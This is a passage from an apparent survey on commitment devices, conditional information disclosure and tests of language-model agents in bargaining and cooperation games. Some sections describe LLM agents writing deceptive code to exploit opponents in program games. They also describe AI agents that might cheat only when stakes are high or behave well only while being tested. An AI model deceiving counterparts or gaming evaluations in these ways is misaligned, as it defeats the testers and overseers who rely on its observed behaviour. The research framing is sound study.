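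Commitment devices can also support outcomes that are worse for both agents than those they would reach without the devices. In the $100 game, where each agent holds out for $70 or yields, each agent's threat point is $30. Suppose both devices follow a plan in which the agents split the money evenly 60% of the time and both hold out the other 40%. Each agent averages $30, less than the $42 it would average in the original game if both agents held out at random 40% of the time. Yet neither gains by changing its device alone, because the other device would then hold out, leaving it with at most $30.

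The theorem also does not specify which good deal the players should choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in an office with a large stack of contracts. The sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first, as people usually do.

This is less reassuring when the sides prefer different contracts, as with the two scheduling programs that insisted on different slots. If A's device in the $100 game carries a plan that gives A $70, and B's carries one that gives B $70, both devices fall back on holding out. That fallback is meant to punish cheating, but here both agents get nothing even though neither tried to cheat.

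### Which devices should players be able to use?

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) objects to results that depend on a hand-picked set of contracts. Suppose two states would each exempt the other's residents from tax if the other did the same. A theorist could allow only fixed tax rates and a contract called a "reciprocal agreement", then show that it is an equilibrium for both states to choose the reciprocal agreement. But the theorist has made cooperation possible by putting that contract on the list. Peters and Szentes wanted to start with the widest reasonable set of contracts and see whether it would include a reciprocal agreement.

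The objection applies to Kalai and colleagues, who chose their commitment devices to make the proof work. In some games, a player can punish a cheater only by acting unpredictably, so Kalai and colleagues left out devices that could see the other side's fallback action and prepare for it. They acknowledged that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in practice.

Peters and Szentes let players write any contract they can express in a formal language that includes arithmetic. Every text in this language has its own code number, so a contract can refer to other contracts by their numbers. Peters and Szentes showed that a contract can also refer to itself this way, which a reciprocal agreement requires. When everyone knows the payoffs, these contracts can support any outcome that gives each player at least its threat-point payoff.

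They also objected to programs that do not cooperate with a program that does the same thing but has different code. Their language can express a contract that accepts any equivalent contract, however it is worded. But no program can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so a court or an agent might be unable to apply such a contract. The contracts in their main proof still check for an exact code number, so, like Tennenholtz's program, they reject equivalents that are written differently.

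FairBot and Oesterheld's program are more practical answers to this objection because they respond to how the other program behaves. But it is hard to say exactly how robust they are because, as Oesterheld told Filan, researchers have no formal definition of robustness. He said it is unclear, for example, how severely a program should punish one that cooperates 95% of the time.

### When players don't know the payoffs

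The folk theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs, but conditional commitments can sometimes help when they don't. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, someone has buried a treasure in one of three places. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They can't talk, and both have to be in the right place to dig it up. Without commitment devices, they can find it at most two thirds of the time.

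Suppose each player can choose a stubborn device, which keeps them at home, or a flexible one. A flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device only if the treasure is at their home. This choice reveals to the other device what the player knows, so the players always find the treasure.

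The players here want the same thing, so they have no reason to mislead each other. Commitment devices achieve less when interests conflict. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that conditional commitments let players with private information reach only outcomes in which nobody would gain by misreporting what they know. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade therefore applies even with perfect commitment devices.

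In the dispute where only B knows how much a fight would harm it, commitment devices could support a peaceful deal that B would accept however large or small that harm. B's device would fight if A demanded more. But when a fight would probably harm B a lot, A still expects to gain more by gambling on a larger demand, so A would not choose this deal if it could set the terms.

Proving B's costs would remove the need to gamble, but it might also reveal a weakness that A could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) therefore adds devices that reveal private information only to a counterpart that is bound to use it as agreed.

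## Disclosing private information

Suppose again that only B knows what a fight would cost it, and that the two sides split the bargaining range evenly. If B's costs were low but it couldn't prove this, it could convince A only by mobilising troops, at a 40% risk of a fight. If B could prove its costs, it would be certain to get its full share of 0.5 without a fight.

### How silence gives the answer away

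Sometimes people disclose all their private information simply because they can prove it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of this result in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can leave facts out but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. If sharing the facts takes no effort or money and the buyer can tell when one is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

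For example, suppose used phones come in five equally common quality levels, worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. Each seller knows their phone's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers compete, so they pay whatever they expect a phone to be worth.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $60. The seller of a $100 phone can get $100 by proving its quality, so that seller does.
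2. Buyers then know that a silent seller does not have a $100 phone. The average of the other four is $50, so the seller of an $80 phone also offers proof.
3. The average of the remaining three is $40, so the seller of a $60 phone offers proof.
4. The average of the last two is $30, so the seller of a $40 phone offers proof.
5. Only the $20 phone is left, so buyers pay a silent seller $20.

Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium, buyers already assume that a seller who stays silent has the worst quality, so nobody has to go through the steps one at a time.

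### What stops the unravelling

Proof may be expensive. If it costs $15, the seller of a $60 phone still provides proof and keeps $45. But the seller of a $40 phone would keep only $25, less than the $30 that buyers pay for an average phone from the bottom two levels. Sellers at those two levels therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell their phones apart.

A small cost of proof need not prevent full disclosure. If proof costs $5, the seller of the $40 phone keeps $35 by offering it, so buyers can again identify every phone. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) proved in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full disclosure can occur despite positive costs more generally, especially when very bad outcomes are fairly common, because silence then looks so bad that disclosure is worth the cost. The cost could be high for advanced AI systems, however. Clifton suggests that running expensive simulations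 of what such a system would do might be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight.

Buyers may also be unsure whether a seller has any proof. Suppose half of the sellers at every quality level have none. Sellers who could prove that their phones are worth $20 or $40 can then stay silent and pass for sellers without proof, and buyers pay a silent seller about $51. Bertomeu and colleagues treat this as another kind of disclosure cost, since having no proof is like facing an infinite cost of providing it. AI agents from different developers could easily have this problem if they don't know how much of each other's inner workings can be inspected.

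Unravelling also requires the other side to be suspicious enough of silence. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Finally, the other side may use the information against whoever reveals it. The seller of a good phone gets a better price by proving its quality, but if a buyer proves that a bicycle is worth $90 to them, the seller can charge $90. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies games like this, in which nobody can gain by revealing everything because the other side then takes the whole surplus. The same is true in the dispute between A and B if A names the terms. A low-cost B gets 0.4 by fighting and 0.4 from the deal that A would offer after seeing proof, so B has no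 reason to prove that its cost is low. A could give B a reason by sharing some of what peace would save.

### A strength that cannot be shown safely

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that would be worse off if it proved its strength. In their example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, country 2 wins a war 75% of the time if it is strong and 25% of the time if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. If country 1 thinks the two cases are equally likely, it offers 0.15, which only a weak country 2 accepts, rather than 0.65, which either type would accept. Country 1 gets 0.5 on average, and the two countries go to war whenever country 2 is strong.

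Now suppose country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. If country 1 makes a sneak attack on the right place, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.1. If country 1 attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.08, so it will not attack if it has to guess.

Country 2 could let inspectors count its army, but the inspectors would also find the weak point. If country 2 is strong, country 1 would then offer 0.65 and attack the weak point anyway, leaving country 2 with 0.55. Country 2 gets 0.65 if it refuses the inspection and goes to war. A strong country therefore refuses, so country 1 cannot treat a refusal as a sign of weakness.

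The longer version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) suggests that AI agents may face a similar problem. If an agent can prove something about itself only by sharing its source code or all the parameters of its neural network, the other side may also learn how to exploit the agent.

### Revealing only to a bound counterpart

Country 2 could safely reveal everything if country 1 first bound itself to fair terms and to leaving the weak point alone. This is conditional disclosure. Suppose the terms give country 2 a share of 0.70 if it turns out to be strong and 0.20 if it turns out to be weak. Both countries then do better than before:

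| | No conditional disclosure | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2, if strong | 0.65, after a war | 0.70 |
| Country 2, if weak | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Country 1, on average | 0.50 | 0.55 |

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalised this by giving each player a commitment device that works as follows:

1. It checks which devices the other players have chosen.
2. It reveals its owner's private information to any player who has chosen the matching device.
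3. If everyone has chosen matching devices, it carries out its part of the agreed plan, which can depend on what they have all revealed.
4. If someone has chosen a different device, it tells that player nothing and punishes them.

Their folk theorem describes which outcomes these devices can support. A player's type is everything that player privately knows. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it is feasible and each type of each player expects to do at least as well as under punishment. Conversely, every equilibrium of such a game meets both conditions.

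Each player works out these expectations knowing its own type but not the other's. The same punishment must also deter every type, because a player who refuses to cooperate may not have revealed which type it is. If the punishment is war, a strong country 2 needs at least 0.65 and a weak one at least 0.15. Country 1 does not know which type it would be fighting, so it needs at least the average of 0.15 and 0.65, which is 0.40. The terms in the table satisfy all three requirements.

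The devices must not reveal private information to anyone they punish, since a cheater could use it to prepare for the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that Peters and Szentes's contracts reveal information unconditionally. This leaves the punisher open to exploitation, so those contracts can support fewer outcomes.

As with the devices of Kalai and colleagues, the players still have to choose the same plan, or their devices will punish each other. Devices that recognise only exact matches are also fragile, as Tennenholtz's program was. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended Oesterheld's simulation program to handle private information. Their program checks whether the other program reveals its owner's type and keeps to the plan but, like Oesterheld's, has a small probability of cooperating without completing these checks. If that probability is 1%, a cheater can gain at most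 about 2% of the highest payoff in the game, and if it is 5%, at most about 11%. The program may also reveal its owner's secret to a cheater, and later punishment cannot undo the disclosure.

### Why nobody has to report honestly

Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade comes from the need to give traders a reason to report their values honestly, and conditional disclosure removes that need. If a bicycle is worth $40 to its seller and $60 to a buyer, the traders' devices can agree to exchange proof of both values and then trade at the midpoint, $50. The seller would gain if the devices believed the bicycle was worth $55 to the seller, but cannot prove a false value. Withholding proof does not help either, because the buyer's device would then refuse to trade. The only remaining requirement is that both traders do at least as well as they would by walking away, and any price between their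 two values achieves that. Every worthwhile trade can therefore happen without a subsidy.

In Forges's version, the devices can bind players but cannot prove anything, so a deal works only if no type would gain by posing as another. The terms in the table fail this test because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.70 instead of 0.20. Without proof, a deal that always avoided war would have to give both types the same share of at least 0.65. That would leave country 1 with at most 0.35, so if it could choose, it would rather make the low offer and risk a war.

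All of this depends on the private information being provable. A factory can show its invoices and a country can show its army, but a bicycle's owner has no similar evidence of the lowest price they would accept. If the owner tells their agent to accept nothing below $55, the agent could prove that those are its instructions, but not that the owner would refuse less. The owner can therefore exaggerate to the agent instead of to the buyer, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem returns. Conditional disclosure should work better for an AI system that bargains for its own goals, if the other side can identify those goals by examining the system.

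### Proving one thing and nothing else

Country 2 would not need conditional disclosure if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. A strong country would then prove its strength as long as the resulting deal gave it slightly more than it expected from war, and silence would again be a sign of weakness. Clifton warns that it may be difficult to limit what a disclosure reveals.

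Partial disclosure can also protect a buyer who would lose by revealing everything. Suppose a software licence costs the seller nothing to supply, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If the buyer proves nothing, the seller's best price is $50, and half the time the buyer does not buy. On average, the seller earns $25 and the buyer gains $12.50.

Now suppose a buyer can prove that their value lies within a range. Those who value the licence at more than $50 prove only that, and the seller's best price for them is still $50. Those who value it at between $25 and $50 prove that, and the seller charges them $25. If the ranges keep halving, every buyer gets a licence. The seller's average gain rises to about $33 and the buyer's to about $17. A buyer with a value of $80 cannot pass for one with a value of $40, because they cannot prove a false claim. Staying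 silent does not help if the seller assumes that a silent buyer values the licence at $100.

Ali and colleagues proved that in games like this, voluntary disclosure can get arbitrarily close to any result the informed side could get by committing in advance to a rule for what it reveals. But the same game also has worse equilibria. In one, sellers treat anything less than full disclosure as a sign of a high value, so buyers reveal their exact values and gain nothing from the trade. They would have been better off if nobody could prove anything. Ali and colleagues found the same ambiguity in insurance, where letting customers share genetic test results could get them better or worse contracts, depending on the equilibrium.

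Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to prove that a number in a signed document is above $50 without showing the number. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out two difficulties with selling an invention this way. First, the buyer must know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but an elephant could also pass that test. Second, a single fact can reveal a lot. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have saved rival programmes from pursuing dead ends.

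In some contests, being able to disclose part of what they know gives players no reason to do so. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two firms that compete for a prize by spending money, which neither gets back, whoever wins. Only the firm itself knows how much it values the prize, and each firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each spends half the square of that value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the firms spend 0.32 and 0.18, wasting 0.5 in total.

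With conditional disclosure, the firm that values the prize more could win it by spending a token amount while the other firm spends nothing. Before learning its rival's value, a firm with a value of 0.8 would expect to gain almost 0.64 from this arrangement, compared with 0.32 from the contest. The arrangement would not work if the firms couldn't prove their values, because the firm with the lower value would pretend to have the higher one.

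### Agents that inspect and forget

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer wants to see it before paying, but once they have seen it, they have it and no longer need to pay. An inventor may therefore show nothing, and investors will not pay for something they cannot examine. Patents and confidentiality agreements help, but Stephenson and colleagues argue that they are expensive to enforce because the inventor must detect and prove every misuse.

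Unlike a person, software can delete what it has seen. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the inventor and the investor each send an agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price. If both accept, the invention and the payment change hands together, and if not, the environment deletes everything.

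Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the inventor shows nothing, the investor doesn't invest and the inventor gets $400,000. In the protected environment, the agents can examine the invention safely and split the extra $600,000 evenly, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor gets $300,000.

The arrangement's safety depends on the hardware. The inventor can divide the secret among several providers so that a minimum number of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose that number is three, each has an independent 20% chance of exposing the theft, and each would pay a $1 million penalty if it were exposed. They would have a 51% chance of avoiding exposure, so by Stephenson and colleagues' formula, stealing a secret worth less than about $2.9 million would be unprofitable. If the secret were worth more, the inventor would reveal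 only part of it.

The agents can also make mistakes, such as offering too much. Stephenson and colleagues found that a budget limit prevents much of the damage. In one of their examples, the limit let the investor tolerate errors up to 50% larger before the arrangement stopped being worthwhile.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies the same idea to other kinds of bargaining. Two countries could let each other's generals inspect their forces and agree on a settlement, if the generals could then forget what they had seen. Using AI inspectors that can forget would solve the weak-point problem. An inspector could see country 2's whole defence, but only the terms of the settlement would leave the protected environment. Those terms might reveal that country 2 is strong, but not where to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton had suggested a similar scheme, in which agents put copies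 of themselves in a secure box to read each other's code. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on something the other side had refused to disclose.

Forgetting can also help one side at the other's expense. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop sees the same customer on two days and does not know what the product is worth to them. If that value could be anything from $0 to $100, a shop that remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day. On the second day, it charges $60 if the customer bought and $30 if not. Some customers therefore refuse a first-day price they would otherwise accept, to avoid revealing that they would pay more. The shop earns an average of $45 over the two days. If it can commit to forgetting the customer, it charges $50 on both days and earns an average of $50. But the customer's average gain falls from $32.50 to $25, so together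 they are worse off.

AI agents will not benefit from a protected environment unless they can recognise that they are in one. An agent cannot see the computer it runs on, so it has to rely on what someone tells it or on an attestation, a certificate from the hardware that shows which program is running. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten language models responded to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent and answered a question about the invention asked by an investor's agent. Another model scored how much the answer revealed, from 0 to 1.

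| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a protected environment | 0.30 |
| It is in one, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in one, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in one, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed, but their reactions to a successful one varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71%. To save time and money, Bottazzi and Park simulated the attestations and ran the models outside a protected environment. Repeating the test inside a protected environment would be difficult, because nobody outside could read the answers to score them. Low scores may also reflect general caution rather than doubts about the hardware. The response to the unsupported claim is more worrying, because a dishonest buyer could easily make the same claim. On average,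 the models revealed almost 50% more after hearing it, and a successful attestation added very little to that.

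## Tests of contracts, mediators and shared code with language-model agents

Commitment devices help only agents that can use them. An agent has to propose a workable contract, recognise a good one from someone else, or work out what another agent's program will do. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do these things.

### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model played with every other model and with copies of itself, under instructions to earn as many points as it could. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

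- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the data swap.
- In a public goods game, three players each decided whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grew by half and all three shared it equally, so a player got back only half of each point it put in. Each player ended up with 1.5 if everyone contributed and 1 if nobody did.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2 and the other got the lower price minus 2. They would get 5 each if both named 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, which drives the price down to 2.
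- In a trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. Trust and sharing gave them 10 each, but the partner could get 20 by keeping everything. An investor who expects this holds back, and they get 4 each.

Without any device, the newer models almost always chose the selfish action, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it contributed only about 20% of the time.

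Tewolde and colleagues then added one device at a time. With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, agents changed partners every round but could see their new partner's recent record. A fuller version of the record also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. With mediation, agents could let a mediator act for them. With contracts, they could agree to pay each other for certain actions.

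The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents captured. They would score 0% if everyone acted selfishly and 100% if everyone cooperated.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
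| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium with any of these devices, so the large differences between them reflect how well the models used each one.

### Writing and choosing a contract

Before each game with contracts, every agent proposed a contract that assigned a number of points to each action. An agent who took that action would collect those points from the others, or give them points if the number was negative. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes took effect only if every agent signed it.

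In the data swap, for example, a contract could let any agent that cooperates collect 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 3 but pays 2, leaving it with 1. If the partner cheats, an agent gets 2 from the payment by cooperating, but only 1 by cheating. Each agent therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

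The models often wrote contracts like this. In 94% of public goods proposals and 81% of Prisoner's Dilemma proposals, cooperating was at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder. Claude's proposals solved it 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models. The vote made up for some bad proposals, since the agents needed only one good one. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time, and the agents were even more likely to sign the winning contract.

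Each mediator proposal stated what the mediator would do for each possible number of sign-ups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of these proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to sign up. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the mediator that won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that signing up was its best choice and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". If only one agent signs up in the data swap, both are worse off, because the mediator then cheats on that agent's behalf. By contrast, once agents have signed a good contract, each should cooperate even if the other makes a mistake.

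Contracts can also move points from one agent to another. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the gain from full cooperation under contracts, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. That figure is very uncertain because Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times. However, they noticed that Claude was sometimes too generous.

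Agents may not need a contract for simpler problems. In a stag hunt, where the agents only have to coordinate on the outcome they all like best, they averaged 3.67 points out of 5 with no added mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.79 with repetition. GPT-4o and Qwen did worst with contracts, perhaps because the extra rules confused them.

### Strangers with a record

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In the data swap, honesty can be worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. The 80% chance should therefore have been enough, and it mostly was when the same two agents kept meeting. With new partners and a simple record, the agents captured only 41% of the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 4% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

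The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also cheated 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just cheated. An agent that punishes a cheater looks like a cheater itself unless others can see its reason. The fuller record should have helped show that reason, but it led to less cooperation. Shorter records worked better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the models may have had trouble making sense of a long history. This is discouraging for open markets, where an agent will often deal with strangers.

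### Selection for individual payoff

If people switch to whichever model earns the most for them, selfish models might take over. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and letting the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Without a device, the agents' share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2% as the cooperative GPT-4o died out. With repetition, the share rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediation or contracts it rose to nearly 100%.

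The devices therefore reversed the effect of selection. Much of the improvement came from replacing models that used the devices badly. Under mediation, GPT-4o had captured only 24% of the gain, compared with 87% for Gemini with reasoning. But the simulation only changed how common six existing models were, and newly trained models might find ways to exploit the devices.

### Programs that read each other

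*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies shared source code, which Tewolde and colleagues did not test. It first tested whether models can predict what a program will do, using 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to say, from the code alone, whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced almost every name. This task is easier than a program game, in which the opponent may also be reading the program that is trying to predict it.

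They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten matches of ten rounds each. Each program received its opponent's code before playing. After every match, the agents could read each other's last program and write a new one. Some pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Others played the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid, earn a point for each coin they take of their own colour and lose two points whenever the opponent takes one of those coins.

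Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some that they could deceive whenever it helped. GPT-4o classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. The agents allowed to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead. Those told not to deceive or exploit mainly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit their opponents. Those told only to maximise their payoff wrote some defences and made some attempts at exploitation. After the first match, only 9.9% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

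The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents, and all three kinds of agent generally did best when paired with an honest one. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the others.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which respond to an opponent's moves. In the Coin Game, they became more complex because the agents had to plan their movements. In one match, a deceptive agent's program simulated the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves before choosing one.

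The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its design suggests. Tit for tat can support cooperation over ten rounds even if neither program reads the other's code. In a one-off deal there are no earlier moves to respond to, so a program would have to rely on the other's code.

Selection also gave less encouraging results than in *CoopEval*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over, depending on how common each was at the start. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

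### Strategies written in prose

Reading opponents' source code has proved unreliable in open competition. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse it failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. The organisers of a 2014 successor tournament gave programs a safe, built-in way to simulate their opponents instead.

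Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can split them evenly or take them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document requires. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. Over both roles, two players get 6.87 each if both share and 4.11 each if both take. If only one shares, it gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55, so each pairing is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

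Mirror won with a total score of 59.1. It shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes scored 40.4. Every strategy except the one that always shares took everything from the one that always takes.

When two copies of Mirror meet, both could share or both could take without violating their instructions. FairBot and Oesterheld's program have built-in ways to escape a similar loop, but in Glass's game the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided the outcome. It reasoned that this kind of strategy is inherently cooperative, so two copies should share. Under the same rules, another judge could have decided that both should take, so agents that rely on a judge need to know how it handles such cases.

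When two other models judged the same 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. A change of wording is also unlikely to prevent cooperation, whereas an extra space would prevent it with Tennenholtz's program. But Glass's documents state their rules plainly, and competitors in an open tournament have reason to disguise theirs, so the agreement between judges is weak evidence that a model could see through a document written to fool it.

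Even perfect understanding did not guarantee cooperation. A strategy called Cooperation Coalition takes from players that are generous to exploiters, including the one that always shares. Chivalry, another strategy, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other and get 4.11 each, when they could have had 6.87. Each cooperates under certain conditions, but their conditions conflict, much like the demands of the two scheduling programs.

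### Agents that learn to commit

Language models' training data includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may recognise the game. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead trained simpler agents from scratch with reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. In each round, every agent announced a planned action, saw the others' plans and decided whether to commit. If they all committed, the system carried out the plans. Otherwise, each agent was free to choose any action.

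In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, they cheated. They also learned to reject any plan in which they would cooperate while the other agent cheated, though they would accept the reverse.

Agents learned to cheat each other both when they had no commitment device and when they could offer payments. Payment contracts worked much better in *CoopEval*, probably because a language model can work out a suitable payment from a description of the game, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error has to find by chance a payment that both sides accept.

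Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and both get nothing if neither gives way. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns giving way, and each gained an average of 0.5 a round.

In public goods games with up to ten players, the agents agreed to more than 99% of joint plans. To encourage agreement, Zhu and colleagues penalized agents during training for proposing plans that would leave any agent worse off than acting independently. Agents from rival developers may not have been trained with such a penalty.

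Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write programs in response to another agent's code. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in all three coordination games where both agents always receive the same payoff. In one of these games, the best pair of actions gives each agent 11, but a mismatch can give each of them −30. The results were unstable in a harder task where two agents had to gather food together.

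These games test coordination rather than commitment, because neither agent could gain by breaking a deal. The agents also took turns revising their programs, so one could read the other's choice and match it. This made coordination easier than it would be for agents that submit their programs at the same time.

### Known payoffs and perfect enforcement

In *CoopEval*, every payment arrives and every mediator acts as promised. If payments could fail, the contract for the data swap would work only when the expected payment was more than the 1 point an agent gains by cheating. A payment of 2 points would have to arrive more than half the time, and a payment of 5 more than a fifth of the time. But with the larger payment, an agent that cooperated with a cheat would lose more whenever the payment failed to arrive.

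The agents also need to know each other's payoffs to set the right payment. Suppose only B knows that cheating would bring it 3 extra points rather than 1. A contract with a payment of 2 would not stop B from cheating, and B would have no reason to correct A's mistake. *CoopEval* gives every agent the full payoffs, so its high scores are evidence about commitment problems but provide little evidence about private information. The bargaining experiments with hidden values and price limits did include private information, but their agents had no contracts or mediators of this kind.

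## Verifying commitments, and the harm that commitment power can do

A conditional commitment works only if each side can tell what binds the other. The theory of program games assumes that each program receives the other's genuine source code. Clifton hoped that advanced AI systems could meet this requirement in practice by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

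A reader asked Clifton and colleagues how an agent would know that it had received a true copy of another agent's code. They replied that the question was important and that the case for optimism can sound stronger than it is. They knew of no work on program games that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that the code was real. They had assumed that very capable systems might solve the problem in ways people cannot foresee. But such systems might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and Clifton and colleagues did not know which ability would prevail.

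### Four things to check

Suppose A is about to swap data with B, an agent that belongs to a rival company. The company shows A a program that sends real data whenever A's program does. A needs to know that:

- the program it has seen is the one the company is running
- the company will not replace it before the swap
- A can work out from the program what it will do
- the company cannot overrule it, either by stopping it or by acting through another channel.

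If any of these fails, A again faces an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Even a genuine copy may prove little, because an AI could give full access to the machine it communicates from while a more powerful version of it runs elsewhere. A might therefore have to keep track of every copy, including those that are offline.

### Why reading a neural network is not enough

Anyone can work out what Tennenholtz's program will do, because it is only a few lines long. The code that runs a neural network can also be short, since it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. But the network's behaviour depends on those numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights through training rather than choosing each one, and there is usually no identifiable line or number that means "keep your promises". A could have a copy of all B's weights and still not know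 whether B would cheat.

A could run the copy and watch what it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that this is possible even when nobody can interpret the system's inner workings. But if an agent cheats in one situation in 1,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it 37% of the time. After 3,000 tests without any cheating, A could be 95% confident that the agent's cheating rate was below one in 1,000, but only for situations like the ones tested. An agent that cheats only when $1 million is at stake would pass every test with a smaller sum. A copy that recognised the test might also behave well until the test was over.

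Ordinary programs can be unpredictable too. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) note that a contract can avoid this problem by requiring the other side to submit one exact program text, as Tennenholtz's program does. This suggests having neural networks only negotiate, and leaving control of the money or data to a short program that both sides understand.

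### Secure hardware

The trusted execution environments that let agents inspect a secret and forget it can also show which program is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a public safety filter, without revealing the agent itself. It works like this:

1. When the filter program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
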